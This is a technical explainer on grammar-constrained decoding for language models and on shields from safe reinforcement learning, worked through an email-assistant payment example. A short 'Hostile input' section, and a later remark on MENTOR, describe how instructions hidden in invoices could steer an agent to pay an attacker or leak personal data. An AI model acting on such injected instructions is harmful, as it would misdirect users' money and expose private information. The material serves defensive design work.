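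The model's tokens make this harder because they do not line up with the units of the grammar. Usually, a lexer first groups characters into terminals, such as numbers or brackets, and a parser then checks their order. Bhat and colleagues point out that a single token can hold a whole terminal (`true`), part of one (`tru`) or several (`}]`). In the payment example, `0}` finishes the number and closes the object. A lexer also can't detect the end of a number until it reads the next character. The checker therefore has to work out which terminals each token could still lead to.

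Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and Gemma 3 has one of 262,000, according to *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026). Running the lexer and parser on every token would take seconds per step, but a usable system needs to take milliseconds. Practical systems therefore compute tables in advance. Many tokens can be accepted or rejected from the parser's current state alone, so only those that depend on the stack have to be checked later. Li and colleagues go further and precompute a classifier of stacks, so that one pass over the stack produces the whole mask. This made computing masks up to 700 times faster for programming languages and up to 30 times faster for JSON schemas.

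Some shortcuts weaken the guarantee. According to Li and colleagues, the SynCode system checks only the first two terminals of each token, which reduces computation but lets some invalid tokens through.

### What the guarantee depends on

Bhat and colleagues call a checker sound if every token it permits leaves text that can still be extended to a valid output, and complete if it permits every such token. Completeness is the token-level version of permissiveness. With a sound checker, any output that finishes with the end token is valid, whatever the prompt contained. In a real product, this guarantee depends on three conditions.

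Generation has to finish before it reaches the length limit. The usual decoding loop, as described in *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026), stops after a fixed number of tokens and returns the text it has, finished or not. The mask enforces the safety property that the text never becomes impossible to complete, but it can't alone enforce the liveness property that the text is finished, because a text field without a maximum length always has room for another character. A developer can fix this by limiting the length of every string and list, the amount of whitespace and the depth of nesting. The longest valid output then has a known number of characters, and since each token contains at least one character, a token limit above that number is always sufficient.

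The decoder also has to support every feature that the schema uses. JSONSchemaBench (Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested six constrained-decoding frameworks on about 10,000 real-world schemas, according to *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026). *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) reports that the frameworks differed substantially in coverage and reliability. If a framework accepted a schema but ignored its maximum payment, it would guarantee a weaker rule than the developer wrote, and the failure would be less visible than if it had rejected the schema.

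The checker also has to be correct, and published ones often weren't. Park and colleagues compared several while developing their own, GreatGramma, and found that the others often crashed or produced incorrect outputs (*Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, 2025). According to Bhat and colleagues, some produced text outside the grammar, some masked valid tokens, and some never finished preprocessing, even on simple grammars. XGrammar, a widely cited system, failed to compile one of the test grammars and looped or crashed on others.

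### A machine-checked proof

GreatGramma combines standard automata to avoid such errors, but it also had one. Bhat and colleagues found it while proving the checker correct in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. They released the work in November 2026, ahead of a conference in January 2027, and believe it is the first end-to-end machine-checked proof for a grammar-constrained decoder.

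The error was that GreatGramma's lexer could permit the end token in the middle of a terminal. The lexer permitted the end token in its start state so that an empty output could end immediately, but for some terminals it returns to that state halfway through. For example, the regular expression (ab)*a matches "a", "aba" and "ababa". After reading "ab", the lexer was back in its start state and permitted the end token, although "ab" is not a complete terminal. The fix was to add a separate start state that the lexer never re-enters.

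The corrected checker is sound and complete, assuming that every character is also a token, no terminal can be empty, and the lexer and parser have no dead ends. The grammar must also have a whitespace character that always ends the current terminal and that the parser ignores. Bhat and colleagues proved that a simple JSON-like language meets these assumptions, with the newline as its separator. Python and YAML may not, because whitespace carries meaning in both.

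The proof doesn't certify the software that model providers run. It takes the lexer and parser as given, so it doesn't rule out mistakes in translating a schema into them. The verified program also contains an exponential-time search, because it was written to make the proof clear.

### How masking changes what the model produces

Even a perfect mask changes the relative frequency of valid outputs. Suppose a model starts with token a 90% of the time and token b 10% of the time. Without a mask, it reaches a valid ending 1% of the time after a and 90% of the time after b, so about 9% of its valid outputs start with a. With the mask, 90% of outputs start with a, because each token has at least one valid ending and the mask therefore permits both.

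When the model writes freely, 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 of its outputs are valid strings starting with a, and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 are valid strings starting with b. If we filter out the invalid outputs, only 0.009/0.099, or about 9%, of the remaining strings start with a. Masking gives a very different result because the mask depends only on whether a valid ending exists, regardless of how probable that ending is.

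This can also happen when a model produces every string equally often. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives the example of such a model generating five-digit binary strings under a grammar that permits all 16 strings starting with 1 but only 00000 among those starting with 0. Each of the 17 valid strings should appear 1/17 of the time. With masking, 00000 appears half the time, because half of the outputs start with 0 and the mask then forces the remaining digits to be 0.

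In ordinary text, restricted decoding can produce a valid sentence with the wrong meaning. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the model's most probable next words, "great" and "huge", are outside the grammar. The model picks "real", the most probable permitted word, and continues with "disaster", although the grammar also permits the correct "major success".

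The distortion at each step depends on Z, the probability the model already gives to the permitted tokens. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) measures this distortion with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which equals log(1/Z). The divergence is 0.01 when the permitted tokens have 99% of the probability and 4.6 when they have 1%. Developers should therefore describe the format in the prompt even when a mask enforces it. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) excluded masking without format instructions from its experiments because the resulting text was incoherent.

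### Corrections and their cost

The exact correction is easy to state. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) defines h(w) as the probability that the model, continuing freely from text w, will end with a valid string. The correct probability for token v is then

p(v | w) · h(wv) / h(w).

In the example with a and b, this gives 0.9 × 0.01/0.099 for a, the 9% found above. But computing h requires adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, which is rarely practical.

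Rejection sampling avoids the calculation by generating outputs without constraints and discarding the invalid ones. It is the validate-and-retry loop without error messages, and it produces exactly the right distribution. In the example, it needs about ten attempts on average, and it needs far more when valid outputs are rarer.

In 2024, Park and colleagues proposed ASAp, a method that learns from the discarded attempts. As *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) explains, ASAp starts with an overestimate of h and lowers it as it finds invalid continuations. The weight of a would start at 0.9 and fall towards its correct share with each failure after a. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that this works well when a few errors make up most of the invalid probability. When there are many possible errors, ASAp has to encounter each one before it can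 exclude it, and becomes about as slow as rejection sampling.

Sequential Monte Carlo methods generate several drafts in parallel. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Tan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the approach for language models, and *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula and colleagues, 2025) developed it. In a simple version, the software multiplies each draft's weight at every step by Z, the total probability the model assigns to the permitted next tokens. It regularly drops drafts with low weights and copies those with high ones.

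Suppose nine of ten drafts start with a and one starts with b, and that invalid continuations show up at the next token. Each a-draft then has a weight of 0.01 and the b-draft has a weight of 0.9. The a-drafts hold 0.09 of a total of 0.99, which is again 9%. The correction is only approximate with so few drafts, because there is a 35% chance that none of the ten starts with b.

Lew and colleagues estimate that their method takes about as much computation as beam search, which also keeps several candidate texts. In experiments by Tuccio and colleagues, the sampling-based corrections generated ten times as much text as their own method, which does the extra computation in advance. It trains the model to favour outputs that are probable before masking and from which the input can be reconstructed. Across three tasks and Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, this training improved greedy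 constrained decoding by 9.8 points on average without slowing it down.

### Whether masking makes answers worse

Researchers have argued about how constrained decoding affects output quality since 2024, when Tam and colleagues reported that models reasoned less accurately inside a JSON schema than in free text. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Thinking Before Constraining* with the original prompts and two of the original models. On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of Llama 3 8B fell from 66.2% to 48.9% when a mask forced it to reason inside JSON. The accuracy of Gemma 2 9B, a model from the same period, rose from 82.7% to 84.2%.

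Such comparisons change two things, because the model receives both a request for JSON and a mask. Lee and colleagues separated the two effects by testing six open-weight models with and without a mask on the same prompts. Requesting a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and adding the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 showed one without the mask. Three recent closed models lost no accuracy on average when given only the request. One of them, GPT-5.4 nano, did badly with masks for formats other than JSON, and its accuracy on competition mathematics fell by 59.4 points when a mask enforced XML.

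Masking can also reduce accuracy more than prompting for the format does. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points on three models. Enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, a noisy 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. Small models may be especially prone to this loss. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that a model with fewer than three billion parameters may need to write out intermediate steps, and a rigid schema makes it fit them into fields designed for other software. The concern is that the output will match the schema but give the wrong answer.

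Nguyen, Silva and colleagues prove in *Constrained Decoding* (2026) that masking the final answer cannot lower the chance of getting it right if the prompt, expected format and preceding reasoning stay the same and the mask permits the correct answer. The masked probability of an answer is its original probability divided by the product of the Z values along its path. Since no Z is above one, the masked probability is at least as high as the original.

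This is compatible with the distortion described above. Suppose that the correct answer in the earlier example is the only valid string that starts with b. Free decoding produces the correct answer 9% of the time and masked decoding 10%, so the mask helps slightly, as the theorem requires. Retrying free decoding until an output is valid raises this to 91%. The mask also changes the kind of error. Free decoding gives an invalid output, which the application can detect, 90.1% of the time and a valid but wrong one only 0.9% of the time. With the mask, 90% of outputs are valid but wrong.

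The theorem does not cover reasoning under the mask, because the mask may remove the steps that lead to the right answer. Several methods from 2026 therefore let the model reason freely and mask only the answer. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen and colleagues switch the mask on when the model is about to produce the end token. Llama 3 8B scored 77.9% on the school mathematics problems this way, higher than with either free text or full masking. Part of the benefit can come from making the answer easier to extract. In one multiple-choice example, the model concluded "Helga" with or without the mask, but converted this into option A only with the mask.

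Lee and colleagues also recovered most of the lost accuracy by having the model answer in free text and reformat the answer in a second call, or by switching on a hidden reasoning phase. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* suggests that a free draft helps because, once it is in the context, the model gives more probability to the permitted tokens (a higher Z), so the mask distorts the model's distribution less. The formal guarantee then applies only to the final part of the output, and the application has to ignore the rest.

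### Large schemas

Provider limits can matter more than any of these effects. Ferguson and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on extracting data from 35 PDF documents, using five schemas that ranged from 12 fields for sports results to 369 for company financial reports. With the schema in the prompt, 107 of 210 outputs (51%) were valid, compared with 77 (37%) in the providers' structured-output modes, which use constrained decoding.

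Most of that drop came from a single schema. All three providers refused the 31-field schema for résumés, for which prompting had produced 26 valid outputs out of 42. Without the résumés, the totals were nearly equal, at 81 and 77 out of 168. Neither mode produced any valid output for the 369-field schema. When the study was done, in February 2026, Anthropic didn't accept recursive schemas or those above a complexity threshold, and Google warned that it might reject very large or deeply nested ones. These limits may have changed since.

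Results with enforcement were mixed for accepted schemas. GPT-5's share of correct fields fell from 86.9% to 70.0% on credit agreements but rose from zero to 32.3% on research papers, where GPT-5.2's share rose from 6.2% to 51.0%. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that very large grammars may exceed internal limits, and that a model running out of space cannot skip the remaining required fields as it could in prompt mode. They did not test these explanations.

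These failures are consistent with the proof, because a rejected schema fails the condition on supported features and a cut-off output fails the condition on length. But a developer with a large schema may get fewer valid outputs with constrained decoding than without it, so testing both modes is worthwhile. Splitting the schema across several smaller calls is another option.

### Valid form and wrong values

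A payment call for 200 satisfies the schema even if the plumber's invoice is for 20. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, published in April 2026, Singh and colleagues measured how often models make this kind of error. They gave 21 models a source, a question and a schema, and compared each value in the response with a human-checked answer. The sources were Wikipedia passages, scanned documents and recorded meetings. All models received the scans and recordings as text, so their errors could not have come from processing images or audio.

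| Source | Records | Best share of exactly correct values (%) | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 5,000 | 83.0 | GLM-4.7 |
| Images | 209 | 67.2 | Gemma-4-31B |
| Audio | 115 | 23.7 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |

On text, GPT-5.4 followed the schema 99.97% of the time but got every value in the object right only 48.6% of the time. In one meeting record, the target market was people aged 15 to 35, but a model returned "25 to 35". The answer had the right field, type and format, so its form did not reveal the mistake.

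The strict scoring marks "United States" wrong where the expected answer is "American", and marks a correct list wrong if it is in the wrong order, so the true error rates are lower. These runs also relied on the schema in the prompt. In a separate test on the audio records, Singh and colleagues turned on the providers' schema enforcement for three models. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 23.7% to 27.0% of values correct, while GPT-5.4 fell from 18.0% to 17.3%. With enforcement, only 80.8% to 95.6% of the outputs followed the schema. The 2,048-token output limit may explain some of the failures.

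A strict schema can also force a model to invent a value. If an invoice gives no amount and the schema requires one, the mask prevents the model from leaving the field empty. The developer can avoid this by permitting null, JSON's marker for a missing value, and explaining in the prompt when to use it.

A grammar or schema can express some facts about meaning as rules about form. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen and colleagues restricted answers to those possible for the task, such as whole numbers from 0 to 999 in a mathematics competition. This improved results more consistently than format rules alone, with gains of up to 17.4%. For the email assistant, the schema could limit recipients to a list of approved suppliers and cap each payment at 500. The assistant could then still send the plumber's money to the wrong supplier, but not to anyone off the list. Enforcing the daily cap would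 still require a running total kept outside the grammar.

Nagy and colleagues note that a context-free grammar, the type that a pushdown automaton recognises, cannot express type safety in programs, because that requires analysing what the code means. Such a grammar cannot enforce Rule C either, since no list of banned words covers every way to describe the neighbour's operation.

### Hostile input

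No prompt can make the model produce a token that the grammar forbids, because the mask depends only on the grammar and the text generated so far. An instruction hidden in an invoice can change the model's probabilities, but a masked token's probability stays at zero. Truncated sampling doesn't protect against such instructions, because its cut-off depends on the model's probabilities. Even with a mask, an attacker can make the model keep writing in a text field until it reaches the length limit, so the application has to check that the output is complete before acting on it.

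The attacker can still choose from every valid output. A hidden instruction could produce a valid payment to the attacker's account, or put the neighbour's medical history in the payment reference. A free-text field can also carry new instructions to the next model that reads it. The mask doesn't make these outputs less likely, so the developer needs other checks on the values.

The guarantee also depends on the developer controlling the schema, because anyone who can supply it decides which outputs are possible and could exclude the safe ones.

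## Shields from safe reinforcement learning

Shields were developed for agents whose surroundings can change on their own, unlike text written under a grammar, which changes only when the decoder adds a token. In such surroundings, an action that looks harmless now can lead to a violation later, so a shield blocks any action that might leave the agent unable to prevent one.

### Learning by trial and error

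In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Over many trials, it learns a policy (a way of choosing actions) that collects as much reward as possible. The usual mathematical model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step and the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

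Developers can punish dangerous actions with negative rewards, but the agent has to try such an action to learn about the punishment. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an overview of the field, points out that even a trained agent may choose a dangerous action. Like an instruction in a prompt, a punishment makes violations rarer without ruling them out.

### Computing a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues compute a shield before the agent starts work, in four steps:

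1. They write the safety rule as an automaton. It reads each observation and action, and it enters an error state as soon as the rule is broken.
2. They write the abstraction as a second automaton, which describes what the environment can do after each action. It leaves out probabilities and any detail that doesn't matter for safety. It may include events that never happen, but it must not leave out any that can.
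3. They combine the two automata into a game. In each turn, the environment picks any observation that the abstraction permits, and then the system picks an action. The system loses if the rule's automaton reaches the error state.
4. They find the winning region, which is the set of game states from which the system can avoid the error state forever, whatever the environment does.

The last step works backwards from the error states. The algorithm starts with a set that contains only those states, then repeatedly adds every state in which, whatever the agent does, the environment has a move that leads into the set. When there is nothing left to add, the states outside the set are the winning region. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the computation takes time proportional to the size of the game.

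The finished shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the game in the winning region. Every state in the region has at least one such action, so the shield never blocks all of the agent's actions.

### An account with a standing order

Suppose the user of the email assistant adds a rule that the account must never go below zero. The balance is 300, and the bank may collect a standing order of 100 at any time. A check of the current balance allows a payment of 250, because 50 is left. If the bank then collects the standing order, the balance falls to −50. Once the payment is made, the assistant can't prevent this, because it can't pay money in.

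| Proposed payment | Balance after payment | Balance after collection | Check of present balance | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150 | 50 | allows | allows |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | allows | allows |
| 250 | 50 | −50 | allows | blocks |
| 350 | −50 | −150 | blocks | blocks |

A state of this game consists of the balance and whether the standing order is outstanding. The error states are those with a negative balance. The first backward pass adds every state in which the balance is below 100 and the order is outstanding, and the second adds none. The shield therefore keeps 100 in reserve until the bank collects the order.

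With a second standing order of 50, the algorithm needs another pass. A balance of 120 covers either collection alone, so the first pass doesn't add it. But collecting the 100 leaves 20 with the 50 still outstanding, and the first pass did add that state. The second pass therefore adds 120, and the reserve rises to 150.

Rule B, the daily cap of 500 per recipient, needs no such planning. Only the assistant's own payments count towards the cap, and it can always stop paying, so every state under the cap is in the winning region. Checking each payment against a running total therefore blocks the same payments as a shield would. A shield is worth computing only if outside events, or delayed effects of the agent's own actions, can cause a violation.

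Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, up to 1 litre a second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow could add 6 litres before the valve could close again. The game used to derive this rule has 602 states.

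### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put a shield. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, so the assistant would learn that it can pay up to 200. A post-posed shield checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe. If the agent supplies a ranked list of actions, the shield takes the first safe one. Otherwise, the shield uses a safe action fixed in advance.

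A preemptive shield leaves the final choice to the agent, but the agent's software has to accept a list of permitted actions. A post-posed shield works with any finished agent, even one that has no information about the shield, but its safe replacement may not be sensible. If the shield changed a payment of 250 to 200, the account would stay above zero but the plumber would be underpaid by 50. For the assistant, the best replacement is usually to do nothing and report why.

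Training with a shield doesn't necessarily produce an agent that is safe without one. If the shield replaces an unsafe action with a safe one and the agent's original choice is credited with the safe action's reward, the agent has no reason to stop choosing the unsafe action. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play a two-player version of Snake. In most experiments, agents trained with a shield learned less safe policies than agents trained without one, even when the shielded agents received a penalty for blocked actions. Developers who train with a shield should therefore keep using it afterwards.

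Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shields interfere as little as possible. For every action a shield blocks, they construct an environment that fits the abstraction and everything observed so far, in which allowing the action creates a risk of violation that the agent can't remove. This guarantee is relative to the abstraction, so a shield can still block actions that would have been harmless in reality. For example, the payment of 250 would have done no damage if the bank never collected the standing order.

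### The 2017 experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on four tasks, and all the shield computation times they report are two seconds or less. In two grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls. In one grid, it also could not stay on a bomb for more than two steps, and in the other, it had to avoid a moving opponent. Only the robots without shields broke the rules, and those with shields tended to learn faster. In the grid with the opponent, the only robot that found the best route had a shield that accepted a ranking of three actions and did not penalize the robot for corrections.

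A simulated car learning to drive around a block never crashed with a shield, but without one it was still crashing into walls at the end of training. In the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out and was not allowed to surface early unless it had picked up a diver. The shield prevented all violations without changing the score. In the water tank, agents with and without shields both found the most energy-efficient policy, but the shielded agents found it much sooner.

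These tasks made the shield's assumptions easy to satisfy. The grid-world shields had exact models of their environments. In Seaquest, the agent received only images of the screen, while the shield read the depth, oxygen and number of divers directly from the simulator. The experiments are good evidence that a shield need not slow learning, but they provide little evidence of how a shield performs when its model is wrong or its readings are faulty.

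### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is that no run ever breaks the rule, as long as four conditions hold:

- the run starts in the winning region;
- every action passes through the shield;
- the abstraction covers everything the environment can do;
- the shield reads the state correctly.

None of these conditions concerns the agent, so the guarantee holds whether the agent is well trained, badly trained, or completely controlled by an attacker. If a hidden instruction in an invoice made the assistant propose the payment of 250 repeatedly, the shield would block it every time.

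The third condition fails if, for example, the bank charges a fee of 30 that the abstraction leaves out. After a payment of 200 the balance is 100, the fee reduces it to 70, and the standing order takes it to −30. Alshiekh and colleagues require the shield to work only in environments that fit the abstraction, so they count the game as won once the environment does something that the abstraction excludes. From then on, the shield allows every action. A developer should therefore add a fallback, such as stopping all payments at the first observation that contradicts the abstraction.

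The fourth condition fails if the displayed balance leaves out a payment that the bank is still processing. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a shield that can keep a vehicle out of every state marked as a collision but can't ensure that the vision system has identified an object correctly.

A broader abstraction is safer only up to a point. If it lets any company collect any amount at any time, no balance is safe, the winning region is empty and no shield exists. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for a robot in unknown terrain. Its shield treats everything outside the robot's view as unsafe and extends the permitted area as the robot discovers more. The shield prevented every collision in the paper's tests. The method suits fixed obstacles, but a contact list or a shared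 folder can change after the agent has looked at it.

Games also grow quickly, because they combine every state of the rule with every state of the abstraction. Current methods can handle games with up to billions of states, according to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Könighofer and colleagues avoid computing the whole game by analysing only the next few steps while the agent carries out its current task. Their shield can miss a trap further ahead, and they can't guarantee that the analysis will finish in time. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a Python library that computes shields for standard training software, but the developer still has to supply the model of the environment.

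Shields are less suited to liveness properties. A post-posed shield could send the plumber's confirmation itself, but the requirement doesn't specify when it should step in. The shield could let the assistant wait ten steps or a thousand and still meet the requirement, but if it sets no limit, the assistant may never send the confirmation. Corsi and colleagues note that an enforceable safety rule always has a single most permissive controller, whereas liveness properties do not. A deadline solves the problem by turning the requirement into a safety property.

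### Shields that tolerate some risk

A classical shield blocks any action that could lead to a violation, even if the chance is one in a billion. In some environments, no action passes this test, because sensors fail and other drones behave erratically. Probabilistic shields instead use the transition probabilities of the Markov decision process (MDP) and accept a small risk.

The most common kind is the delta-shield. Let V(s) be the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching a bad state from state s, and Q(s, a) the lowest achievable probability after taking action a there. The shield allows a if

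δ · Q(s, a) ≤ V(s),

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. If δ is 0.5, an action may at most double the lowest achievable risk. The safest action always passes, so the agent never gets stuck.

A delta-shield does not limit the risk of the whole run. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three steps. The last step has an unavoidable 10% risk of failure. In each of the first two, the agent can choose a harmless action or one with a 10% risk. Taking the risky action once gives a total risk of 1 − 0.9², or 19%, which is less than double the minimum of 10%. A shield with δ at 0.5 therefore allows it at the first step, and by the same calculation allows it again at the second. An agent that takes both risks fails 27.1% of the time. If the developer's limit was 20%, either risky action alone would stay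 within it, but the shield allows both.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* defends ignoring a risk once it has passed without harm, because a shield that kept counting it would restrict the agent for an accident that never happened. This is a reasonable way to control risk from now on, but it doesn't support the claim that at most 20% of runs will fail, which is usually what a developer wants to know.

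### Why no shield can do both

A classical shield is sound and leaves every safe policy untouched. Heck and colleagues prove that this combination is impossible in general for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 100%. Their counterexample has five states and begins with a coin toss. After either result, the agent can choose a harmless action or one that is certain to fail. The limit on the overall risk of failure is 50%.

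A policy that takes the failing action only after heads, or only after tails, has a risk of exactly 50%, so it is safe. A policy that takes it in both cases always fails.

Suppose the coin lands on heads and the agent proposes the failing action. The shield has no information about what the agent would have done after tails. If it blocks the action, it interferes with the safe policy that fails only after heads. If it allows the action, it has to block the failing action after tails, because otherwise some agent would fail every time, and it then interferes with the safe policy that fails only after tails. Either way, it breaks one of the two requirements.

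A policy's risk depends on every branch that a run could take, but a shield observes only one of them. This isn't a problem when the risk limit is zero, because any risk on a single branch makes the policy unsafe. A developer could try running the language model on the other branches to see what it would do, but the number of branches multiplies with each step.

### Weaker guarantees

Heck and colleagues propose several shields that give up part of one requirement. The shields differ in what they assume about the branches the run did not take.

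| Shield | Assumption about the other branch | Where it allows the failing action | Highest possible risk in the coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | The agent acts as safely as possible | After heads and after tails | 100% |
| Pessimistic | The agent acts as dangerously as possible | Nowhere | 0% |
| Saturated | The agent stays within a share of the limit fixed in advance | After heads only, after tails only, or sometimes after each | 50% |

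The optimistic shield keeps a running total of risk. For each choice, it multiplies the probability of having reached that point by the amount the choice adds to the lowest achievable risk. It intervenes once the total would exceed the limit. In the coin toss, the failing action adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 after either heads or tails, which is just within the limit. The shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it can allow an unsafe one.

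The pessimistic shield assumes the worst case until the agent has made enough safe choices to bring that case under the limit. It is sound, but in the coin toss it permits no risk, even though the developer was willing to accept 50%.

A saturated shield is sound and could not leave any more policies untouched without becoming unsafe. There are usually many such shields, because the permitted risk can be divided in many ways. In the coin toss, for any p between 0 and 1, one such shield allows the failing action with probability p after heads and 1 − p after tails, for a total risk of 50%.

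Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists. To approach one, they start with the strictest shield and go through a log of the agent's past choices, permitting each choice if the worst case stays within the limit. The order matters because useless choices early in the log can use up the allowed risk before useful ones are considered. The shield can also learn in use, but only between runs. If it updated during a run, it would permit the failing action after whichever side the coin landed on, and the total risk would return to 100%.

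The shields were compared in simulations. In one, a delivery drone was trained to maximise its reward without regard to safety, and the limit on the risk of reaching a bad state was 20%.

| Shield on the drone | Risk of reaching a bad state (%) | Actions allowed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 100 |
| Classical | 0.0 | 20.7 |
| Delta-shield, version with a fixed margin | 24.0 | 100 |
| Built from a log | 20.0 | 65.6 |
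| Built during use | 16.0 | 53.8 |

The delta-shield in this test limits the added risk to a fixed amount instead of a multiple, and it had no effect. The original version would have been no more useful, because a policy with no risk existed in every simulation. V was therefore zero at the start, and that version would have blocked every risky action, as a classical shield does. The shields built step by step used most of the permitted risk and stayed within the limit. They answered at least 700 queries a second, which is fast enough for many uses.

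*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Le Court et al., 2025) also obtains a strict guarantee by adding information to the state. Both methods require the developer to know the relevant probabilities, which may not exist for an attacker's behavior. If a saturated shield allows the failing action after heads and an attacker controls the coin, the agent can fail every time.

### Token masking as a game without an opponent

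Constrained decoding is a simple kind of preemptive shield. The state is the text so far, the actions are tokens, and the mask is the list of safe actions. The winning region is the set of texts that can still be completed into a valid output. *Attention Meets Reachability* proves that masking is sound by the same argument that Alshiekh and colleagues use for shields. Every permitted move stays inside the winning region, so the output can never leave it.

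The environment in this game makes no moves of its own. When the decoder picks a token, the text only grows by that token, so the abstraction is exact. The decoder always has the correct state because it wrote the text. Masking can therefore offer a proof that holds for every input, while most shields' proofs hold only if their model of the environment is accurate.

*Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) states that the guarantee of masking concerns "what the decoder can emit, not what the model prefers". A shield's guarantee likewise concerns the actions an agent can take, not its preferences. Neither mechanism ensures that the model finishes its text or the agent completes its task.

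Shielded agents and language models with grammar masks usually differ in training. Alshiekh and colleagues show that learning algorithms that converge to the best policy in an ordinary MDP also do so with a shield, because the shield and the environment together form another MDP. The agent learns to do well within the shield's restrictions. Most language models are not constrained by a particular grammar until after training, which is one reason masking can push them into improbable text.

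### Agents without a trustworthy model

An email assistant deals with people, websites and files, and nobody has an abstraction that covers everything they might do. Rule C, for example, forbids sending personal data to outsiders, but a colleague who receives the neighbour's medical history might forward it to a friend. If the abstraction includes this possibility, the shield has to block every email that contains personal data, even to colleagues who need it. Otherwise, the shield can't rule out the leak. The shield would also have to determine whether an email contains personal data, which depends on what the email means.

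Shields are more promising for the parts of an agent's work that pass through a few well-defined operations, such as payments or the order of steps in an approval process. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) builds shields for tool-using agents that follow a written manual. In its example, an agent that books business trips has to check the distance before booking, can't book flights under 500 km, and can choose business class only for an urgent trip with no economy seat available.

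Claude Opus 5 translates the manual into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always, never or eventually happen. Software turns the result into a game and marks which tools are unsafe in each state and which bring the task closer to completion. A separate solver checks the arguments of each call. MENTOR also prevents the agent from ending the session while a duty remains open, up to a limit on the number of calls. This lets it handle some requirements that blocking alone cannot enforce.

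The shield can either return a text message that explains why it blocked a call and suggests another, or mask tokens that would lead only to unsafe tool names and raise the probability of useful ones. The token version restricts each argument separately, so the agent can still write a call whose values are acceptable individually but not in combination. MENTOR therefore also checks the finished call.

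A shield can block an agent's wrong steps, but it can't ensure that the agent finds the right ones. Anand and colleagues measured the share of tasks that an agent completed correctly on all five attempts. The text version raised this share from 34% to 61% for GPT-5.4 mini on airline tasks, but only from 23% to 26% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on retail tasks, a difference well within the margin of error.

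The exact part of MENTOR also depends on two inexact parts. Anand and colleagues test the translated manual against example runs but have no proof that it matches the original. While the agent works, another language model converts the user's request and some tool results into the labels the game needs, such as whether a distance is under 500 km. If a label is wrong, the shield applies its rules to the wrong state. The labeling model reads text from the same outside sources as the agent, so prompt injection could affect it too. MENTOR checks only tool calls, so it has no control over what the agent writes to people.

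### Learning the model from traces

In *PROBGUARD*, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026) try to learn a model of the agent and its surroundings from past runs. A developer chooses a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety. For a household robot, these could be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for more than ten minutes. Each combination of answers is one abstract state. ProbGuard counts how often one state followed another in the past runs and turns the counts into probabilities. In their example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on in the next state 31 of those times, so the estimated probability of that transition is 16.85%.

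The result is a Markov chain, which is like an MDP with no choices. ProbGuard uses it to compute the probability that the run will stay safe, given its current state. If this probability falls below a threshold, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to the prompt.

Wang and colleagues give a statistical bound for these estimates. With enough traces, the computed probability of staying safe is within a chosen margin of the true one, with a chosen level of confidence. This rests on several assumptions:

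- The next abstract state depends only on the current one. If the robot behaves differently after an interruption and no recorded fact captures this, the assumption fails.
- The chosen facts include everything relevant to safety. The bound covers errors from having too few traces, but not errors from a poor choice of facts.
- The traces come from the same conditions as later use. A new version of the language model, or an attacker who changes the agent's behaviour, makes the old counts misleading.

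The last assumption is a major difference from a shield, whose guarantee doesn't depend on the agent's behaviour at all.

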